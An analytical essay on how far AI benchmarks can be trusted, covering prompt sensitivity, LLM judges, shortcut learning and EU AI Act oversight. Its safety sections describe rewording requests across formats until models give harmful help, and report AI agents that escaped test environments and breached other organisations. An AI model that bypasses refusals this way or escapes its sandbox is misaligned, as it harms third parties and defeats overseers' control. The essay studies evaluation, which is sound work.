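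The students' marks are better evidence, because no program was involved in the marking. Hua and colleagues take them to show that templates have minimal effect on correctness. Yet on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, whether Gemma-2 was right depended on the template. The same was true of 7 questions in 50 on ARC-Challenge. The model's overall accuracy there hardly moved, presumably because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A steady average is enough for a leaderboard, but for a person asking a single question, the template can still determine whether the answer is right.

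Some of these changes might have happened without any rewording. Hua and colleagues ran the models with deliberate randomness switched off, but models, particularly commercial ones, can still vary a little from run to run. They did not report repeated runs of the same prompt for comparison.

In a 2026 test of 23 models, Kostić and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the template fixed. The reworded prompts did not ask for a different form of answer, so the mechanism that Hua and colleagues describe should have had little effect, but scores still fell. On SQuAD, the researchers marked the same answers in three ways. After the synonym changes, scores fell by an average of 4.2 points under exact match, 3.4 under a measure of shared words and 1.8 under a measure that gives credit for answers with a similar meaning. The loss was smaller under more lenient marking, which supports Hua and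 colleagues, but some of it remained. Lenient marking probably reduces the loss by less than these figures suggest, because the similarity measure gives even poor answers substantial credit and so has less room to fall.

AMEGA, the set of clinical cases in the same study, already uses a language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. Average scores fell by only 1.25 points out of 50 after the synonym changes and 0.54 after the grammatical ones. Its rankings still changed more than those on MMLU, which is scored by a rule. A language model judge can't keep rankings steady when the models' scores are close together.

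### The judge has a prompt too

A model judge follows written instructions, which can also be worded in many ways. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of their instructions on 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the judges received identical instructions five times, agreement was 0.89. With reworded instructions, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, though its results table averages 0.40. Among people doing the same work from the same reworded instructions, agreement was 0.80.

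The judges would look better in Hua and colleagues' experiment than those figures suggest. Most of the tasks asked for a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and Fleiss' κ counts a 7 and an 8 as no closer than a 1 and a 10. The judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. In the newer study, the most similar task was rating correctness against a reference. The average κ for that task was 0.47, but one judge model, GPT-oss-120B, reached 0.85.

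Rewording the judge's instructions sometimes changed which model won. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under each of the five versions, using 100 answers per task. The rankings were identical on one set of dialogues. On correctness in SQuAD v2, however, Kendall's τ averaged only 0.18, and either GPT-4o or Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first, depending on the version. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result from a very small test, in which two wordings led judges to prefer the same response on only seven or eight questions out of ten.

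None of this overturns Hua and colleagues' main result. They kept the judge's instructions fixed for each benchmark, and an erratic judge would normally add variation between templates rather than hide it. One of their figures shows this added variation on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points when Gemini itself was the judge and only half a point when GPT-4o-mini was. A judge that accepted every answer could hide variation, but the students' verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where agreement was moderate.

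Subasic and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on a judge use several prompts, as Stanovsky's group recommends for the models under test. On three datasets with human ratings, scores from the best single wording correlated with those ratings at 0.44 to 0.49, and scores averaged over five wordings at 0.54 or 0.55. Whether five wordings do better than five runs of one wording is still an open question.

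### Robustness and competence

The GPQA and ARC-Challenge results suggest that wording matters most when a model is unsure of the answer. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, several of whom had worked with Stanovsky on DOVE or the 2024 tutorial, tested this idea in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, each in 24 versions that combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Across the 54 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy explained 92% of the variance in robustness.

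On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is favourable, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness 81% to 94%. Had errors fallen at random across questions and versions, robustness would have been 33% to 54%. That baseline is easy to beat, however, because robustness will exceed it on any benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also told the models to give only the final answer and scored them by comparing strings, so a badly formed answer would lower both accuracy and robustness and make the two look more closely related. The accuracies they measured were mostly close to published ones, which leaves limited room for such scoring errors.

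Competence does not fully explain robustness. GPT-oss-120b and GPT-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. A model can also be consistently wrong. In an earlier benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% on a set of financial questions but had the highest robustness of the 14 models listed, 0.63 on that benchmark's own scale.

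Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones after MMLU questions were reworded. This looks like the opposite result, but the two findings are compatible because a fall in average accuracy differs from inconsistency on individual questions. A model that already scores near chance has little accuracy to lose, and a question damaged by rewording does the most harm to the score of a model that could answer the original.

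Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness, because models will become robust as they master each task. That is reasonable advice for someone deploying a model on a task it has mastered. It is less useful for leaderboards, because developers compete on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, and this evidence suggests that wording matters most on those benchmarks.

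Tests on newer models are few and do not settle the dispute. According to *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), models in the GPT-5.2 family still varied substantially with the prompt format on multiple-choice questions about images. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measured how far each response differed from the response to the original prompt. That measure would count a correct answer in different words as instability, the confusion Hua and colleagues warn about.

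### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would collect written answers from current models under many templates, then score every answer both by the benchmark's usual rule and by people who can't see the template. Half the templates would keep the answer format fixed and vary only the instruction, much as *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) keeps the set of possible answers fixed while paraphrasing the instruction. The other half would vary both. Each model would also answer one unchanged prompt as many times as there are templates, to show how much its answers vary without any rewording.

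If the instability comes from the scoring, the human marks should vary no more between templates than between runs of the unchanged prompt, and the rule's marks should vary mainly when the format does. If it comes from the models, the human marks should vary more between templates than between runs, even with the format fixed. Hua and colleagues have done part of this test, but without the repeated runs or the fixed format. An easy first step would be to have people re-mark a few thousand of the responses stored in DOVE. The original responses all come from small models, but Habba and colleagues have since added results from Llama-3.3-70B.

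If scoring is the main cause, leaderboard users who read the answers themselves can worry less about phrasing, and should prefer leaderboards with a careful scoring rule or a judge whose verdicts people have checked. Developers whose software has to parse the answers should still care about format, because their software may reject the same answers the benchmark's rule does. If the models are the main cause, better scoring won't help, and users should look for scores averaged over many prompts, treat models a few points apart as tied, and try the leading candidates with the wording their own work requires.

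## Can a benchmark show that a system is capable or safe?

Averaging over many prompts and grading every answer correctly makes a benchmark score stable, but the score may still measure something other than the intended ability. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures the intended ability its construct validity. Regulators also want to know whether a system that behaves well on a test will behave well once people use it.

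Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that no existing benchmark can show that a system is capable or safe. Stanovsky and Habba wrote the paper with two colleagues from the Hebrew University's law faculty. They argue that models often pass a test by using accidental patterns in its data, and that nobody knows which features of an input determine what a model does. A tester therefore has no basis for predicting how a model will behave on inputs unlike those in the test. If they are right, laws that rely on benchmarks before release will let unsafe systems be certified.

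### Shortcuts in the data

Researchers call an accidental pattern of this kind a shortcut. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Doctors need the diagnosis before anyone inserts a drain, so the original score was of little use to them.

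Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that designers can never remove every shortcut from a benchmark's data, either by adding counterexamples or by filtering out the questions that a model answers easily. They describe an arms race in which designers filter more strictly and developers build larger models that pick up subtler patterns. The first models tested on HellaSwag scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. On DROP, a reading test that Stanovsky helped create, scores rose from 47 to 88.

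They use four training phrases to illustrate the difficulty. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once on each side, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and may then mistake "not very good" for praise because it contains "very good". Designers could also balance pairs of words, then longer combinations, but if they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the data would contain nothing to learn.

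Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every such pattern is desirable. Someone who asks who the president is, with no other context, usually means the current one, and a model should learn that default. They suggest letting models decline to answer or ask for clarification when the context is unclear.

This work concerned models trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset as the test, which let them learn its quirks. General-purpose models are now usually tested without such training, so a quirk in one dataset should help them less, unless the test questions have leaked into their training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* supports its claim about shortcuts with a paper from 2018, and newer evidence is needed to show that the claim applies to today's models.

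### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

Some of that evidence comes from logic puzzles. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested whether models work out what other people know or just recognise a familiar type of puzzle and apply its usual solution. In the classic version, two children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and one child's forehead is muddy. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy. The muddy child sees a clean forehead, so she knows that hers is muddy. Once she says so, the other child knows that his is clean, because if his were muddy too, she would have been unsure.

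The researchers generated 1,400 puzzles with ten characters each. They based them on three classic stories and four new ones, including one about gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final. In half of the puzzles, all the characters could see one another, and a simple formula gave the answer. In the other half, each character could see only a random selection of the others, so a solver had to list the possible situations and eliminate them round by round.

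The table shows the macro F1 scores of the four models in the main analysis. A perfect score is 1, and random yes-or-no answers would score about 0.5.

| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
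| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference with a full view. Gabay and colleagues conclude that models handle surface changes much better than earlier work suggested, which qualifies the emphasis on wording in Stanovsky's other papers. But every model did much worse with a partial view. All four would have earned near-perfect but misleading scores for reasoning about knowledge on a benchmark of only classic puzzles.

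However, the partial-view puzzles also take more work to solve, because they begin with 56 possible situations. The models may have failed because the solutions were long rather than unfamiliar. Testing them on unfamiliar puzzles with short solutions would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 is lower than guessing would produce, probably because it often answered "I don't know", which was never correct in these puzzles. In practice, wrongly answering "I don't know" is usually safer than giving a confident wrong answer.

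The answer format probably affected the results too. The prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, and only the first line counted. Five of the nine models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored close to chance even on the classic muddy children puzzle, so Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Only the four that did well reason before answering by default. The other five probably had to answer before they had worked anything out, so their scores are poor evidence of whether they can solve the puzzle.

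### What a score is evidence for

In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), the Stanford researcher Reuel made a similar criticism of GPQA, a benchmark whose scores developers often advertise. Anthropic had presented Claude Opus 4.5's 87% on GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. The benchmark consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Reuel doubted that they necessarily require reasoning. Even a valid score would not show whether the model could write a research paper.

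Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found the same complaint in a review of about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. Bar exams, for instance, emphasise what language models are good at, and lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They also cite a finding that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

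These critics disagree about how far benchmarks can be fixed. Reuel considers many benchmarks broken but thinks researchers know at least some of the ways to fix them, and helped to compile 46 good practices for benchmark design. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot yet be the main way to assure safety, but see no reason why AI could not have assurances like those for cars and drugs. Stanovsky and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think reliable testing before release would require major breakthroughs in understanding how models work.

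This pessimism could be tested using criterion validity, one of the types of validity that Reuel lists. A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with a known standard or predict an outcome outside the test. If models that did better on a safety benchmark went on to cause less harm per million conversations, the benchmark would be useful even if nobody understood why. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes no measurements of deployed systems, so it cannot rule out such a link.

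Some abilities can be shown without a benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which included its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people only have to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture correctly. Prompt sensitivity and lenient marking cannot cast doubt on such a result. The proof shows that the models can solve a problem this difficult, but it is weak evidence of how reliably they would solve the next one, because a failure rate can't be calculated from a single success.

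Dangerous abilities can be discovered in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. One incident is enough to show that a model can do harm. Safety is harder to show because it depends on everything the model might do, and no number of harmless responses rules out a harmful one.

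### A safety benchmark in 20 formats

Stanovsky and colleagues used AIR-Bench to test how stable safety scores are. The benchmark contains 5,694 harmful requests in 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, and a model scores well by refusing them. They took ten requests from each of 16 categories and used the group's PromptSuite tool to put each one into 20 formats, changing details such as capital letters and the wording of the introduction. They ran all 160 requests in every format on 11 open models, including Llama 3.3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o-mini judged the 35,200 responses.

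For most models, the gap between the best and worst formats was at least 5 percentage points, and for Mixtral it was as high as 20. In some cases, a model refused a request in one format and gave detailed help in another. The judge's verdicts may include errors, and the paper reports no human check of them.

A range of 5 points is weak evidence that the format matters, since it amounts to only eight of the 160 requests. If a model's responses to about 18 of the requests were coin tosses, its scores over 20 runs would typically span 5 points even if the format had no effect. Mixtral's result is much harder to explain by chance, because its scores would typically have spanned about 15 points even if every response had been a coin toss.

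The paper's significance test doesn't settle the matter. Stanovsky and colleagues compared conditions in pairs using McNemar's test, which looks at the cases where two conditions give different outcomes. They report that a median of 11 out of 45 pairs differed significantly. But the test may have covered only half of the 20 formats, since 10 formats make 45 pairs. All 20 would make 190, and the 11 models would make 55.

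They also mention no correction for running many tests. If the formats made no difference, about two of the 45 pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Eleven pairs passed, which is well above that, but one unusual format among the ten could account for nine of them. So the test suggests that some formats matter, but it doesn't show that most do.

An unstable score can still be informative. A model that refuses 90% to 95% of requests, depending on the format, is safer on this test than one that refuses 50% to 55%. The experiment shows that testing with only one format gives an imprecise refusal rate. The researchers did not measure behaviour in use, so their results don't show that the rate is unrelated to it.

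For safety, though, the average may be the wrong summary, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until the model complies. If a model refused 95% of the time and each rewording were an independent attempt, it would comply at least once in 20 attempts for 64% of requests. The true figure would probably be lower, because some requests are much easier to refuse than others and so real attempts are not independent. A more useful measure would be the share of requests that a model refuses in every format, which others could calculate from the data Stanovsky and colleagues have published.

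### Crash tests and drug trials

Stanovsky and colleagues contrast AI benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers know how speed and a car's construction affect the result of a crash, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed. There is no comparable rule for predicting a model's response to one prompt from its response to another, even when the prompts differ only in punctuation.

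But crash tests can also miss weaknesses. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, introduced a test in which only a narrow part of the car's front strikes a barrier. Just three of the first 11 cars were rated acceptable or better, although nearly all had done well in other frontal tests. Engineers can use physics to extrapolate to lower speeds, but they could not rely on the older tests to predict how cars would perform in this type of crash.

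Regulators often approve drugs without a full causal theory of how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still debate how it works. A clinical trial can support approval because it measures the outcome directly, in patients chosen to resemble those who will take the drug. Regulators watch for rare harms after approval. Trials don't guarantee that a drug is safe for every patient, but they show how often it helps and how often it causes common side effects. Stanovsky and colleagues may be right that a guarantee requires causal understanding, but researchers can estimate a failure rate without it.

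AIR-Bench falls short of a clinical trial in other ways. Its requests are not a random sample of what users ask, and developers can change a model after the test. Users may also search for ways to make a model fail, which patients don't do with a drug.

The multi-prompt evaluation Stanovsky recommends elsewhere only partly solves this problem, because testing 20 formats of a single request gives poor evidence about, for example, long conversations or other languages.

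Testers could instead sample real conversations. If they chose 3,000 at random and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million conversations, and someone would have to judge them all. The estimate would also go out of date whenever the model or its users changed, and a random sample could easily miss a rare attack. Before release there are no real conversations to sample, although a developer could first release the model to a small group of users.

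### Two tiers of regulation

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify uses of AI by risk instead of relying on benchmark scores. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, driverless cars and legal decisions, would require human oversight and audits of the system's real outputs. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, generating images and recommending content, would need only clear warnings or disclaimers, like the labels on hazardous household products. Regulators could apply this scheme without following every change in the technology. The audits would also provide the samples of real use that benchmarks lack.

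Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing a system could start approving its decisions without checking them, and call for research on keeping reviewers engaged. Someone who reviews 200 decisions a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time will see about two errors a day, and may stop looking closely. The most direct way to check whether reviewers catch errors is to add unannounced cases with known answers and count how many errors they miss. This is also a benchmark, although it tests the person and the system together.

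It is also unclear how the proposal applies to general-purpose chatbots, even though its main evidence comes from the kind of model they run on. No one could review every reply before a user sees it, and a warning label would do little to protect a person in crisis who asks about self-harm.

### What EU law already requires

*Beyond Benchmarks* criticises the European Union's AI Act but cites the 2021 proposal, not the law as adopted. Eriksson and colleagues list several roles for benchmarks in the Act, including helping to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of those models must also carry out adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and report to the authorities after release.

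For high-risk systems, the Act already contains much of what Stanovsky and colleagues want. In the European Commission's edition, *Article 14* requires that people be able to monitor these systems, override their outputs and stop them, and *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

Article 14 also addresses the rubber-stamp problem by requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not make people check more carefully. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the companies that provide systems and those that use them.

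Most of these protections for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the oversight rule applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

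The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It may also ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market (European Commission, *Article 93*).

The evaluations need not rely on published benchmarks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request the same access that a developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (internal parameters). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would make it harder to train a model on the test questions.

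The Commission has so far used these powers mainly to ask questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc reports that it was still assessing their replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

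Both companies' incidents happened during testing, before any release. The proposal in *Beyond Benchmarks* would not have covered them, because both of its tiers regulate systems already in use. The AI Act may not cover them either, since it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers such failures.
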